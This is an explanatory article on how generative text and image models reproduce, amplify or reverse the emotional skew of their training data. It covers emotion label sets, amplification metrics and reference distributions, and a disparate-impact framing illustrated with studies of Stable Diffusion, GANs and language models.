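# How generative models amplify the most common emotion in their training data, and how to measure it

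## Emotion categories and the most common emotion in training text

Generative models learn to produce text, images or sound from large collections of examples, which rarely express all emotions equally often. Restaurant reviews lean towards pleasure, for instance, while most posts about scientific papers express no emotion. A model trained on such a collection may reproduce its mix of emotions, shift towards a different mix, or amplify the imbalance, so that the most common emotion in the training data takes up an even larger share of the output. Telling these outcomes apart requires labelling emotions and counting how often each one appears in the training text.

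A text generator writes one word (or fragment of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that, given the words so far, it assigns a high probability to the word that came next in the examples. Suppose a collection holds 100 sentences that begin "The food was", and 60 continue with "great", 25 with "fine" and 15 with "awful". A well-trained model will give "great" a probability near 0.60 and "awful" a probability near 0.15. To write, the program uses these probabilities to pick a word, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next word. The rule for picking is called decoding.

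*Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2018) describes this effect of frequency in phone keyboards that suggest phrases. When one group of texts in the training data outnumbers another, the model favours a phrase from the larger group over an equally relevant phrase from the smaller one because the first phrase appears more often, even though nothing in the procedure refers to emotion.

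### Categories and valence

Most work on emotion in text starts from a short list of categories, usually the psychologist Paul Ekman's six: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. Researchers commonly add "neutral" for text without emotion. *BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum et al., 2025) applied this list to nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages, and annotators could choose several emotions for one text.

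Only one of Ekman's six, joy, is clearly positive, which makes the list a blunt tool for text full of thanks, praise and jokes. Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020), in *GoEmotions*, drew up a finer set for comments on the forum site Reddit, with 27 emotions plus neutral, and a rule for folding the 27 back into the six:

| Basic emotion | GoEmotions categories |
|---|---|
| Joy | admiration, amusement, approval, caring, desire, excitement, gratitude, joy, love, optimism, pride, relief |
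| Sadness | disappointment, embarrassment, grief, remorse, sadness |
| Anger | anger, annoyance, disapproval |
| Fear | fear, nervousness |
| Disgust | disgust |
| Surprise | confusion, curiosity, realization, surprise |

Eighty-two raters labelled 58,009 Reddit comments, with three or five raters per comment. Neutral made up 26% of all labels, compared with less than 4% if the labels had been split evenly over the 28 categories, and admiration was 30 times as frequent as grief. The labels were this uneven even though Demszky and colleagues had tried to balance the comments beforehand. They used a rough emotion model to classify the candidate comments, then removed some of the comments for every emotion more frequent than the median. Because of this filtering, the published counts do not show how often each emotion occurs on Reddit.

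A collection's *emotion distribution* is the share of its texts under each label, and its *majority emotion* is the label with the largest share, even if that share is well under half. Both depend on the label set. The folding rule combines the comments from twelve categories under joy but leaves disgust as a single category, so joy can be the majority emotion even when none of the twelve would be on its own.

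*Valence* is how positive or negative a text is, whichever emotion it expresses. Anger and sadness, for example, are very different emotions with similar valence. In *EmoBank*, Buechel and Hahn (2022) had people rate about 10,000 English sentences for valence on a five-point scale, with 3 as neutral. The raters also scored arousal (from calm to excited) and dominance (how much control the person has over the situation).

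The most common emotion in a collection can be positive even when most of the texts are negative. In a collection of 100 texts, for example, 40 might express joy, 25 anger, 20 sadness and 15 fear. Joy is the most common emotion, but 60 of the texts are negative. A generator that amplified the most common emotion would produce a larger share of joyful texts than its training data contains, while one that amplified the more common valence would produce a larger share of negative texts.

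### Whose emotion the label records

Buechel and Hahn give the example of the headline "Italy defeats France in the World Cup Final". This sentence could receive three different emotion labels. The journalist who wrote it was presumably neutral. A reader in Rome may well feel joy. An *emotion classifier*, meaning any model or word list that assigns emotion labels, could return sadness if it treats "defeats" as an unhappy word.

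Ratings also depend on whose emotion annotators judge. In EmoBank, one set of annotators judged the writer's emotion and another judged what an average reader would feel. The reader ratings were significantly farther from neutral for the same sentences.

In most datasets, someone other than the writer labels the writer's emotion. Muhammad and colleagues explicitly define their target as the emotion most people think the speaker might have felt. The GoEmotions raters named the emotions the writer expressed without knowing who the writer was or which forum the comment came from.

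*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well readers can guess a writer's emotions. It collected 729 posts from 123 American social media users, who labelled the emotions they saw in their own posts using the GoEmotions categories. Strangers and five language models then labelled the same posts. Their agreement with the writers was measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false labels. Strangers who matched the writer in age group, gender and race scored 0.32, other strangers 0.28 and the models 0.40. On average across the categories, the strangers found less than a third of the emotions that the writers had reported.

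The models in that experiment, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are several generations old, and newer ones may do better. But some of the gap probably comes from information missing from the post, which a better model cannot recover. An emotion distribution therefore describes assigned labels, which only loosely reflect feelings.

### The positive lean of common words

In *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, the largest study of emotional skew in everyday language, Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2015) examined single words. They assembled 24 corpora (bodies of text) in 10 languages from books, news, Twitter, web pages, subtitles and song lyrics. They took the most frequent words in each corpus, about 10,000 per language and 100,000 in all. Native speakers rated how each word made them feel, from 1 (saddest) through 5 (neutral) to 9 (happiest). Each word received 50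 ratings, about five million in total.

Dodds and colleagues use "positivity bias" narrowly, to mean that the median of the average scores of a corpus's 5,000 most common words is above 5. This was true of all 24 corpora. The bias barely depends on how common a word is, since the average score typically falls by only about 0.1 over 10,000 places in the frequency ranking. It does vary with the kind of text. Among the four English corpora, song lyrics had the lowest median and books the highest.

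David Garcia and two colleagues questioned the ratings themselves, suggesting that the cartoon faces on the rating scale had nudged people towards higher scores. Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2015) answered in *Reply to Garcia et al.* that, for the words their survey shared with another large one, the two medians differed by only 0.07 points. The critics had themselves found a positive lean earlier. In *Positive words carry less information than negative words*, Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer (2012) examined emotional word lists in English, German and Spanish. The lists were balanced, but people used the positive words more often. It seems safe to conclude that vocabulary has some positive lean.

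The finding's implications for texts are much less clear, and this is the more serious objection. Languages of the World's *More on "language as a vehicle for happiness"* (2015), a linguist's response to the study, criticizes it for equating language with words, which are only a small part of language. (The post also objects to the sample, because six of the ten languages are Indo-European.) The study's own scores illustrate the problem. "Not" scores 3.86, "the" 4.98 and "best" 7.18, so "not the best" averages 5.34, which is on the happy side of neutral, even though the phrase would be a complaint in a restaurant review.

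Dodds and colleagues conclude, as they already did in a 2014 preprint (Dodds, Clark and colleagues), that the positive bias in words "in no way asserts all natural texts will skew positive". Later work from the same group still analyses words rather than whole texts, but describes the lean differently. In *Ousiometrics*, Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues (2026) weighted words by how often they occur in seven English corpora and concluded that the underlying tendency is towards safe, low-danger words, with the positive lean as one aspect of it.

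Word counts and sentence judgements can also give conflicting results on real training data. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares the small BabyLM training corpus with the text used to train BERT, an older language model. BabyLM has a higher proportion of emotion words, especially words of joy and surprise. Counting only joy words would wrongly suggest that BabyLM is the more positive corpus, since a classifier that judged whole sentences rated it more negative than BERT's training text.

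### Collections with different majorities

Reviews avoid the single-word problem, because the writer attaches a star rating to the whole text. Arnold and colleagues tabulated three collections that a developer could easily download, all rated from 1 to 5 stars:

| Collection | Reviews | Mean stars | Median stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (restaurants) | 196,858 | 3.59 | 4 |
| TripAdvisor | 1,621,956 | 3.93 | 4 |
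| Amazon | 82,456,877 | 4.16 | 5 |

All three means are above the midpoint of 3, and a median of 5 means that at least half of the Amazon reviews have the top rating. But stars measure valence only roughly, and they don't identify the emotion. Arnold and colleagues note that even one-star reviews often contain friendly phrases, such as a mention that a friend recommended the place. They also report that one-star reviews are longer, averaging 146.6 words against 115.4 for five-star reviews. Since a model learns from every word, complaints make up a larger share of its training text than of the reviews.

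In other collections, the majority is neutral. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) cites a study of 487,610 tweets about scientific findings in which 81.7% were neutral, 11.0% positive and 7.3% negative. Its own analysis, which used a language model as the classifier, also found neutral to be the most common category, but the size of the neutral share depended on the model's instructions. Deleting the definitions of "positive", "negative" and "neutral" from those instructions lowered the neutral share by nearly 25 percentage points, to 47.9%, and raised the positive share from 16.7% to 36.9%.

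Human-written text can also lean negative. *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023) compares answers written by people, in English and Chinese, with ChatGPT's. Among the human answers, neutral was again the largest class, but negative answers clearly outnumbered positive ones. The majority is neutral if neutral counts as an emotion and negative if it does not. Demszky and colleagues, for example, leave neutral out of most of their analyses because they do not regard it as an emotion. By that convention, a generator that amplified the majority emotion would produce gloomier text than people do.

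### Feeling, writing and keeping

A skewed collection can get that way at three points. People feel some emotions more often than others, they write some of them down more readily, and collectors keep some of the resulting texts and discard the rest. As a rough model, let $f_e$ be how often people feel emotion $e$, $w_e$ the chance that they write about it when they do, and $k_e$ the chance that a collector keeps the text. The share of the emotion in the finished collection is then

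$$p_e = \frac{f_e\,w_e\,k_e}{\sum_j f_j\,w_j\,k_j}$$

with the sum running over all emotions $j$. Suppose joy makes up 40% of what people feel. They write about 30% of their joyful moments and 20% of the others, which brings joy to 50% of what exists in writing. If a collector keeps 90% of the joyful texts and 60% of the rest, joy ends up at 60% of the collection. A minority feeling has become the majority emotion, and no model has yet seen the data. (The formula ignores fiction, whose authors can write fear without feeling any.)

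The finished text alone is not enough to determine how much each step contributed. The first two steps are especially hard to separate, and the best-known idea in the area, the "Pollyanna hypothesis", combines them. The psychologists Boucher and Osgood proposed it in 1969, and *Sentiment Analysis of Children and Youth Literature* quotes it as the claim that people tend to "look on (and talk about) the bright side of life", where looking is the first step and talking is the second. The star ratings are ambiguous in the same way, because an average of 3.59 is equally consistent with most diners being content and with disappointed diners not writing reviews. Deciding between the two explanations would require a survey of everyone who ate there.

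Data collectors document some of their filtering. The builders of C4, a large web corpus for training language models, used lists of banned domains and toxic keywords, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Such filters may remove more anger than joy. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024) conjectures that they do, but does not measure it.

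Researchers who build datasets for studying emotion select texts differently. Muhammad and colleagues preferred sources rich in emotion, so their data should contain less neutral text than an ordinary sample, and they removed texts with excessive expletives. Demszky and colleagues dropped whole forums where more than 30% of comments looked neutral. They also deleted comments with offensive or adult terms but kept merely vulgar ones, which they considered central to learning about negative emotions.

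## Reproducing, amplifying or changing an emotional skew

Take a collection of 100 texts in which 50 express joy, 20 sadness and 10 anger, while the other 20 are neutral. Joy is the majority emotion. A model trained on the collection then writes 100 new texts, and the same emotion classifier labels both sets. The model's output could differ from the training data in several ways:

| | Joy | Sadness | Anger | Neutral |
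|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 50 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Reproduction | 50 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Amplification | 65 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Reduction | 40 | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| Flattening towards neutral | 40 | 16 | 8 | 36 |
| Change of direction | 25 | 45 | 10 | 20 |

*Reproduction* means that the output has the same emotion distribution as the training data, within sampling error. *Amplification* means that the most common emotion gains share. *Reduction* means that it loses share to other emotions but remains the most common. *Flattening* turns some texts of every emotion into neutral ones. A *change of direction* means that a different emotion becomes the most common.

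Reduction and flattening both lower joy to 40 texts, so its share of all texts is the same in both cases. To distinguish them, we can measure joy's share of the emotional texts. This share is 62.5% in the training data (50 of 80) and after flattening (40 of 64), but 50% after reduction (40 of 80).

A model can also reduce an emotion's share of all texts while increasing its share of the emotional ones. Suppose the output contains 45 joyful, 10 sad, 5 angry and 40 neutral texts. Joy has fallen from 50% to 45% of all texts but risen from 62.5% to 75% of the emotional texts. The model therefore appears to reduce joy if neutral counts as an emotion, but to amplify it if neutral is left out, as Demszky and colleagues usually do. It is safest to publish both figures.

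### Overall shares and shares within one kind of prompt

Most generators respond to a *prompt*, the instruction or opening text that a user supplies. The mix of prompts affects the mix of emotions, and this can make the overall share misleading. In the following invented case, the model writes only birthday messages and restaurant reviews:

| | Joyful texts in the training data | Joyful texts in the output |
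|---|---|---|
| Birthday messages | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Restaurant reviews | 12 of 20 (60%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| Both together | 84 of 100 (84%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |

The model amplified joy in both birthday messages and reviews, but joy's overall share fell by nine points because users asked mostly for reviews, which are joyful less often than birthday messages. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

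It is just as easy to mistake a change in the mix of requests for amplification. If the model had kept exactly to 90% and 60%, and users had asked only for birthday messages, 90% of the output would have been joyful, compared with 84% of the training data, even though the model handled each kind of request just as its training data did. The overall share still matters because it reflects what readers come across, but it doesn't isolate the model's contribution.

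### Generators without prompts

Some image generators take no prompt, which removes this complication. One type is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network makes images while another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. In *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining*, Tan, Shen and Zhou (2020) examined StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on photographs of faces. They used classifiers to label 10,000 generated faces for gender, age, race, eyeglasses and smiling, which is the closest of these attributes to emotion.

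Their measure of imbalance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal shares. For an attribute that a proportion $p$ of the faces have, it is

$$D = p\,\log\frac{p}{0.5} + (1-p)\,\log\frac{1-p}{0.5}$$

This is 0 when exactly half the faces have the attribute, and it grows as the split becomes more lopsided. The output was more imbalanced than the training data on all seven attributes:

| Attribute | Training data | Output |
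|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 0.191 | 0.246 |
| Age | 0.034 | 0.059 |
| Smiling | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| Gender | below 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Black | 0.576 | 0.603 |
| Asian | 0.279 | 0.319 |
| White | 0.042 | 0.057 |

Combinations of attributes showed the same pattern. For age and eyeglasses together, the imbalance rose from 0.299 to 0.408.

If the logarithms are natural, the eyeglasses figures correspond to a change from about 80–20 to 84–16 in percentages. The smiling figure grew twentyfold, but this corresponds to a change from about 53–47 to 64–36.

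The measure gives a 64–36 split the same value whether the smiling or the unsmiling faces are in the majority, so a rise in it could mean either amplification or a reversal. If 53% of the training faces smiled and only 36% of the generated ones did, the imbalance would rise exactly as it did here, but the majority would have switched from smiling to unsmiling. Amplification is the safe reading for eyeglasses, because a reversal would require the rarer group to jump from 20% to 84%. For smiling and gender, which were nearly even in the training data, the published values are compatible with either outcome.

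Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, found instead that a closely related generator reproduced the racial makeup of its training data. They had people, not a classifier, label the perceived race of 1,000 images from each set. They also trained models on faces that were 80% Black and 20% white, 50% each, and 20% Black and 80% white. In every case, the share in the training data fell within the margin of error of the share in the output.

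The two results conflict less than they seem to. About 4% of the faces in the Flickr photographs that both teams used were Black, according to Maluleke and colleagues' annotators. With a share that small, chance can move the result from 1,000 images by about one percentage point either way. On the same reading of the logarithms, Tan and colleagues' figures imply that the share of Black faces fell by less than one point, which a test with 1,000 images would probably miss.

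Maluleke and colleagues did find clear amplification when they drew images from the trained model using truncation, a common technique that steers the generator towards the average face to improve quality. At a strong setting, the share of Black faces fell from 4% to 0%. In a model trained mostly on Black faces, truncation favoured Black faces, so the direction of the effect depended on which group was the majority in the training data.

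Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, found a similar dependence in diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step. One of their training sets consisted of handwritten digits, 90% of them on the background colour assigned to that digit. The trained model produced the assigned pairing in less than 90% of images when it used few steps, and in more than 90% when it used many. Because the same model reduced or amplified the skew depending on the number of steps, any statement about a model's output has to include the settings used.

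The closest look at smiling comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*. They labelled real and generated celebrity portraits with one classifier and measured how far each attribute's share had moved. For clear-cut attributes such as eyeglasses, the average shift got as low as 0.71 percentage points. For attributes that come in degrees, including smiling, the lowest average was 3.25 points. The likely reason is that many faces only half smile, so a slight change in the images pushes many of them across the classifier's dividing line. Most emotions come in degrees too, so a shift of a few points in an emotion's share is weak evidence of amplification. (Zhang and colleagues also ignore the direction of the shift.)

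### Matching prompts with captions

When a generator takes prompts, its outputs should be compared with training examples that match those prompts. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) showed that the measured amplification depends heavily on which training examples are chosen. They studied gender, not emotion, in Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a public collection of captioned pictures from the web. For each of 62 occupations, they used four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 images per prompt. They compared these with training images whose captions mentioned the occupation.

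If $T$ is the percentage of women in the training images for an occupation and $G$ the percentage in the generated ones, the amplification is

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

Women appeared in 25% of the training images for "engineer" but in 10% of the generated ones. The distance from an even split grew from 25 to 40 percentage points, so $A = 15$.

But many training captions state the person's gender, unlike the prompts. They do this more often when the person's gender is unusual for the job. For example, 68% of the captions for female mechanics mentioned gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Among engineer captions without gender words, only 10% of the images showed women, and $A$ is 0 for engineers when measured against these captions.

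Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with progressively closer matches. They averaged the results over occupations and prompts:

| Comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption that mentions the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

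Choosing better-matched captions removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification, and using the captions themselves as prompts removed about 95%. The second figure somewhat overstates the reduction, because the generator nearly always draws a woman when a caption specifies one, which leaves little room for amplification. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points. Some amplification probably remains, but it is far smaller than the first comparison suggested. It also varies with the prompt's wording. With both restrictions in place, "A photo of the face of" an engineer or other worker gave 1.11 points, while "A portrait photo of" gave 8.72.

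The formula cannot detect a change of direction. If women made up 30% of the training images and 70% of the output, both figures would be 20 points from 50% and $A$ would be 0. Seshadri and colleagues left out the occupations where the majority switched like this, so their averages don't measure reversals.

The problem with captions probably applies to emotion too. Suppose half of the dog stories in a training collection are happy and half are sad, but most of the sad ones have a heading such as "A sad story". A user who asks for "a story about a dog" will mostly get happy ones. The model has amplified joy relative to all the dog stories, but it may have exactly reproduced the mix of happy and sad stories among those without such a heading.

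### Cheerful prompts and fearful images

Mehta and Buntain (2024), in *Generating Fearful Images*, measured emotion itself, using prompts that real users had given Stable Diffusion and the resulting images. One classifier labelled the emotions in the prompts. Another, which they trained on 118,102 labelled pictures, assigned each image one of eight emotions. A dash in the table means that the classifier had no label for that emotion or that the study gave no figure for it.

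| Emotion | Prompts | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 43% | 7% |
| Joy | 18% | – |
| Surprise | 11% | – |
| Amusement | 9% | 20% |
| Awe | – | 12% |
| Contentment | – | 6% |
| Anger | 6% | 9% |
| Disgust | 5% | 4% |
| Fear | 5% | 33% |
| Sadness | 4% | 8% |

A second text classifier, with a different set of labels, classified 54% of the prompts as joy, the most common label, and 10% as fear. Mehta and Buntain also had GPT-4o, a later system from OpenAI, make new images from 200 of the prompts. Fear was again the most common emotion in the images, at 38%.

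Stable Diffusion changed the direction of the prompts' emotional skew instead of amplifying their majority emotion. Amplification would have made the images more exciting or joyful than the prompts, but excitement nearly disappeared. We can't tell from these results whether the model amplified the fear in its training data, because Mehta and Buntain did not measure how many of the training images evoked fear. If a third of them did, the model reproduced that share, whereas if half did, the model reduced it.

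Individual emotions can be compared only roughly, because the prompts and images have different sets of emotion labels. Joy was not an option for the images, so some of it was presumably labelled as amusement or contentment. Grouping the labels by valence avoids most of this problem. Anger, disgust, fear and sadness add up to 20% for the prompts and 54% for the images, a gap too wide to be explained by the different labels for positive emotions.

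Two other differences are harder to correct for. The image classifier gave every picture exactly one emotion and had no neutral label, so a picture with only a hint of menace could count fully as fear. Also, the text classifier labelled the wording of the prompt, while the image classifier predicted what a viewer would feel. "A castle at night" contains no frightening word, but a painting of one may well be eerie. Mehta and Buntain checked 200 of the image labels by hand and accepted 86%, which shows that the labels were mostly plausible, but not that fear was the strongest emotion in those images or that a viewer would have called them emotional at all. The shift towards negative images is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

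### Five reference distributions

"Amplified" has no meaning until the reference distribution is named. Roos and colleagues make this point about research on image generators, where some studies compare the output with real-world statistics and so cannot show whether a model enlarged the skew in its training data or merely copied it. With invented numbers, a single output in which 60% of the texts are joyful can support five different verdicts:

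| Reference distribution | Joy in the reference | Verdict on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for five labels | 20% | Three times its equal share |
| The prompts' own emotion | 25%, with sadness at 55% | Change of direction |
| Human text for the same task | 70% | Reduction |
| All training data | 50% | Amplification |
| Training texts that match the prompts | 60% | Reproduction, if the other shares match too |

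**Equal shares** can serve as the ideal without any data. They suit questions of fairness between groups of people better than questions about emotion, since few people want birthday messages to express as much disgust as joy. They also depend on the label set, because joy's equal share is one fifth with five labels and one sixth with six. Zhang and colleagues point out that the choice of ideal doesn't affect the difference between the excess in the training data and the excess in the output. If joy rises from 50% in the training data to 65% in the output, its excess grows from 30 to 45 points with an ideal of 20%, and from 10 to 25 points with an ideal of 40%. The increase is 15 points either way. Measuring whether the model amplified joy therefore doesn't require an ideal, though judging whether its output is too joyful does.

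**The prompt's own emotion** is a sensible reference when the output should keep the mood, as in a continuation of someone's story, but a poor one for replies, because a good answer to a frightened message is usually calm. *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) compared Reddit and Twitter posts with several language models' responses and continuations. Much of the output for negative posts was neutral or positive, and some positive posts led to neutral text. Relative to the posts, this change is partly flattening, but the models may still have reproduced how people in their training data answer such posts.

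**Human text for the same task** shows how a model differs from people who received the same request. It also works for commercial models whose training data is secret. But it can't separate a skew the model inherited from one it added. For example, if 50% of the reviews people write for the task are joyful, but 60% are joyful in both the training data and the model's output, the model seems to have amplified joy when it only reproduced its data.

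The usual definition of amplification implies comparing a model with **all its training data**, which requires access to the data and a great deal of labelling. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) did this for gender, labelling about 200 million people depicted in a public collection of captioned images. For more than 2,000 words for social roles, it compared how often the word appeared with images of women with how strongly models associated it with women. A linear fit accounted for 60–70% of the variation in the models' gender skew.

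That result shows that the training data predicts much of the skew, but it doesn't measure amplification. If a model doubled every skew in its data, a straight line would still fit perfectly, with a steeper slope. The remaining 30–40% doesn't measure amplification either, since it includes indirect associations in the data, as Girrbach and colleagues note.

Comparing a model's output with a matched subset of its training data comes closest to isolating what the model itself does with a request. But the matching can hide a difference that users still experience. When a person asks Stable Diffusion for an engineer, it produces a woman 10% of the time, although a quarter of the engineers in its training images were women. The amplification disappears when the comparison is limited to training images whose captions contain no gender words, but users still see a smaller share of women than the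 full training data contains.

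## Disparate impact as a description of unequal emotional output

In US law, a rule or system has a *disparate impact* when it is neutral on its face but produces markedly unequal results across groups. The idea seems to fit text generators, which can lose most of the sadness in their training data without any rule about sadness. But the law protects groups of people, and it isn't obvious who or what the groups are in emotional text.

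### The rule in employment law

The Supreme Court first accepted the idea of disparate impact in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required new applicants for its better-paid jobs to have a high-school diploma and pass two aptitude tests. The requirements applied to everyone, but Black applicants failed to meet them far more often than white applicants, and the company couldn't show that the requirements had much to do with the work. The Court ruled that such requirements violate the Civil Rights Act of 1964 even if the employer doesn't intend to discriminate.

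Disparate impact does not require intent, unlike *disparate treatment*, which means treating someone worse because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. A fire department that rejects a woman because she is a woman commits disparate treatment, and she has to prove the motive. If the department instead uses a strength test that most men pass and most women fail, the unequal pass rates are enough to start a disparate impact case. The department can then defend the test as a *business necessity* by showing that the job requires that much strength.

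The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), which enforces US employment discrimination law, has a rule of thumb, set out in 1978 hiring guidelines, for how unequal results have to be. Under this *four-fifths rule*, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact. If a company hires 60 of 100 male applicants and 42 of 100 female applicants, the women's rate is 42/60, or 70%, of the men's, which is below the threshold. If it hired 48 women, the ratio would be exactly 80%, which would not count as evidence under the rule.

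The guidelines allow exceptions. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. For example, if five men and five women apply and the company hires three men and two women, the ratio is only 67%, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 100%. The guidelines also tell employers to look for equally valid selection methods with less adverse impact, so a useful test can still be challenged.

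Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) explains that federal enforcement has shrunk since an April 2025 executive order directed all agencies to give disparate impact claims low priority. The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. In June 2026 the Justice Department called the EEOC's approach unconstitutional, but HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) notes that employers remain liable under the Civil Rights Act itself.

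Disparate impact is an analogy when applied to emotional text, and none of this makes an excessively cheerful chatbot unlawful. The guidelines cover hiring, promotion and similar decisions, and they protect groups defined by race, sex or ethnicity. They don't cover disability discrimination, which falls under other laws.

### A ratio for algorithms

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015), turned the four-fifths rule into a test for any procedure that gives people a yes-or-no decision:

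$$R = \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{disadvantaged group})}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{advantaged group})}$$

Here $P(\text{yes} \mid \text{group})$ is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, such as a job or a loan. They kept the legal cut-off of 0.8. The formula doesn't require knowing how the procedure works or why anyone built it that way, which makes it convenient for machine learning models whose decisions are hard to explain.

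The disparate impact ratio requires choosing one outcome as favourable, and that choice can change the result. If a company hires 98% of men and 94% of women, the ratio of hiring rates is 0.96 and the company passes easily. Its rejection rates are 2% and 6%, a ratio of 0.33. Employment law settles the choice by comparing selection rates, but a generated text has no selection rate. The favourable outcome could be joy or the absence of anger, and the same generator might pass under the first choice and fail under the second.

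### Emotion categories as groups

The most literal way to apply the ratio to emotional text is to treat each emotion as a group. An emotion's selection rate is then its share of the output divided by its share of the reference distribution, and sadness suffers an adverse impact if its rate is lower than joy's. This produces usable metrics, but unlike the groups in the law, these depend on the label set. A generator that never wrote about grief would fail the test with the 27 GoEmotions categories but might pass with Ekman's six, where grief counts as sadness.

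### People whose experience belongs to a rare emotion

A shortage of sad or angry text could affect some people more than others. In *Do LLMs Authentically Represent Affective Experiences of People with Disabilities*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2025) told GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral to imagine being a person with a disability and to write a social media post introducing themselves. Six descriptions of the person, six topics and ten repetitions gave 360 posts per model. For comparison, they collected 1,250 Reddit posts whose writers mentioned having a disability.

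A word-list program rated 99.7% of GPT-4o-mini's posts and 96.4% of Gemini's as positive, with Mixtral in between, while 53% of the real posts were negative. A second classifier found signs of moderate or severe depression in 47% of the real posts. It found them in 15 of Gemini's posts, one of Mixtral's and none of GPT-4o-mini's. All 16 came from prompts that asked for a person with depression. Each model wrote 60 posts from such prompts, so the classifier found no such signs in 45 of the posts Gemini wrote as a depressed person.

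The comparison is somewhat uneven because the models were asked to introduce themselves, which people tend to do cheerfully, while many Reddit users come to a disability forum because something has gone wrong. One of the six forums was about depression, but this can't explain the whole gap, because even if all 204 of its posts were negative, about 44% of the posts in the other forums must have been negative too. Scoring posts with a word list also misclassifies some sentences, but hardly enough to make a half-negative collection look almost entirely positive.

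The existing results establish that the models misrepresent disabled people's experience, but not that the misrepresentation is *disparate*. Establishing that would require also asking the models to write as people without disabilities, a comparison Bombieri and colleagues leave for future work. If those generated posts were also 99% positive, while real posts by people without disabilities were 90% positive, the models would distort disabled people's experience far more. If half of the real posts by people without disabilities were negative, the distortion would be about equal for both groups.

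Even a flattering portrait may do harm. Bombieri and colleagues draw on disability scholars' criticism of "inspiration porn", meaning portrayals of disabled people as uplifting examples for everyone else. The worry is that readers will praise people for coping with an inaccessible building instead of making it accessible. That harm is plausible, but the experiment measured only the text, not its effect on readers.

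### Demographic groups and the emotions attached to them

In the usage closest to the law, disparate impact means that a generator portrays familiar groups, such as women and men or Christians and Muslims, with different emotions. For *BOLD*, Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) had language models complete 23,679 sentence openings from Wikipedia, such as "As a religion, Islam emphasizes the", and compared the results with Wikipedia's own sentences. The models were GPT-2, BERT and CTRL, which can be set to imitate a particular part of its training data. All three predate the training on human preferences used for current chatbots, so their skews come mainly from their training text.

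Before measuring emotion, Dhamala and colleagues replaced people's names with "Person" and the names of religions with "XYZ", so that the names could not affect the scores. Each figure below is the percentage of texts about Christianity that expressed an emotion minus the percentage for Islam. A negative number means the emotion was more common in texts about Islam.

| Source of the text | Joy | Sadness | Anger | Fear |
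|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7.00 | −0.17 | −0.76 | 0.42 |
| BERT | −2.61 | 0.17 | 0.17 | −0.75 |
| GPT-2 | 5.16 | −0.16 | −1.67 | −2.66 |
| CTRL, imitating Wikipedia | 1.99 | −2.84 | −0.66 | −3.16 |
| CTRL, imitating a Reddit forum | 5.42 | −5.82 | −4.55 | −6.16 |

In Wikipedia, the main difference is in joy. Every model in the table narrowed or reversed that gap, but GPT-2 and both versions of CTRL associated more fear with Islam, which Wikipedia did not. Measuring only joy would have made these three models look fairer than Wikipedia. There were only 639 openings for all seven religious and spiritual beliefs, so gaps of a point or two may be chance, but the consistent pattern for fear is less likely to be.

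In the same work, the disparate impact ratio depends heavily on which outcome is counted as favourable. Across all the texts about actors, 6.9% of those about men and 4.7% of those about women were negative, a ratio of 0.68, which fails the four-fifths rule. Counting texts that were *not* negative gives 93.1% and 95.3%, a ratio of 0.98, which passes.

Kadan, P. and colleagues (2023), in *Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?*, used the threshold of 0.80 explicitly, but for models that predict emotions instead of generating text. They trained four language models to label sentences as anger, fear, joy or sadness, then gave them pairs of sentences that differed only in the group. One model labelled "Tasha fell in love with the Christian man's looks" as joy and the same sentence about a Muslim man as fear. For each emotion, they divided the lower group's rate by the higher group's. For Christians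 and Muslims, three of the models had these ratios:

| Predicted emotion | BERT | GPT-2 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.923 | 0.600 | 0.825 |
| Fear | 0.857 | 0.883 | 0.810 |
| Joy | 0.455 | 0.545 | 0.856 |
| Sadness | 0.666 | 0.467 | 0.533 |

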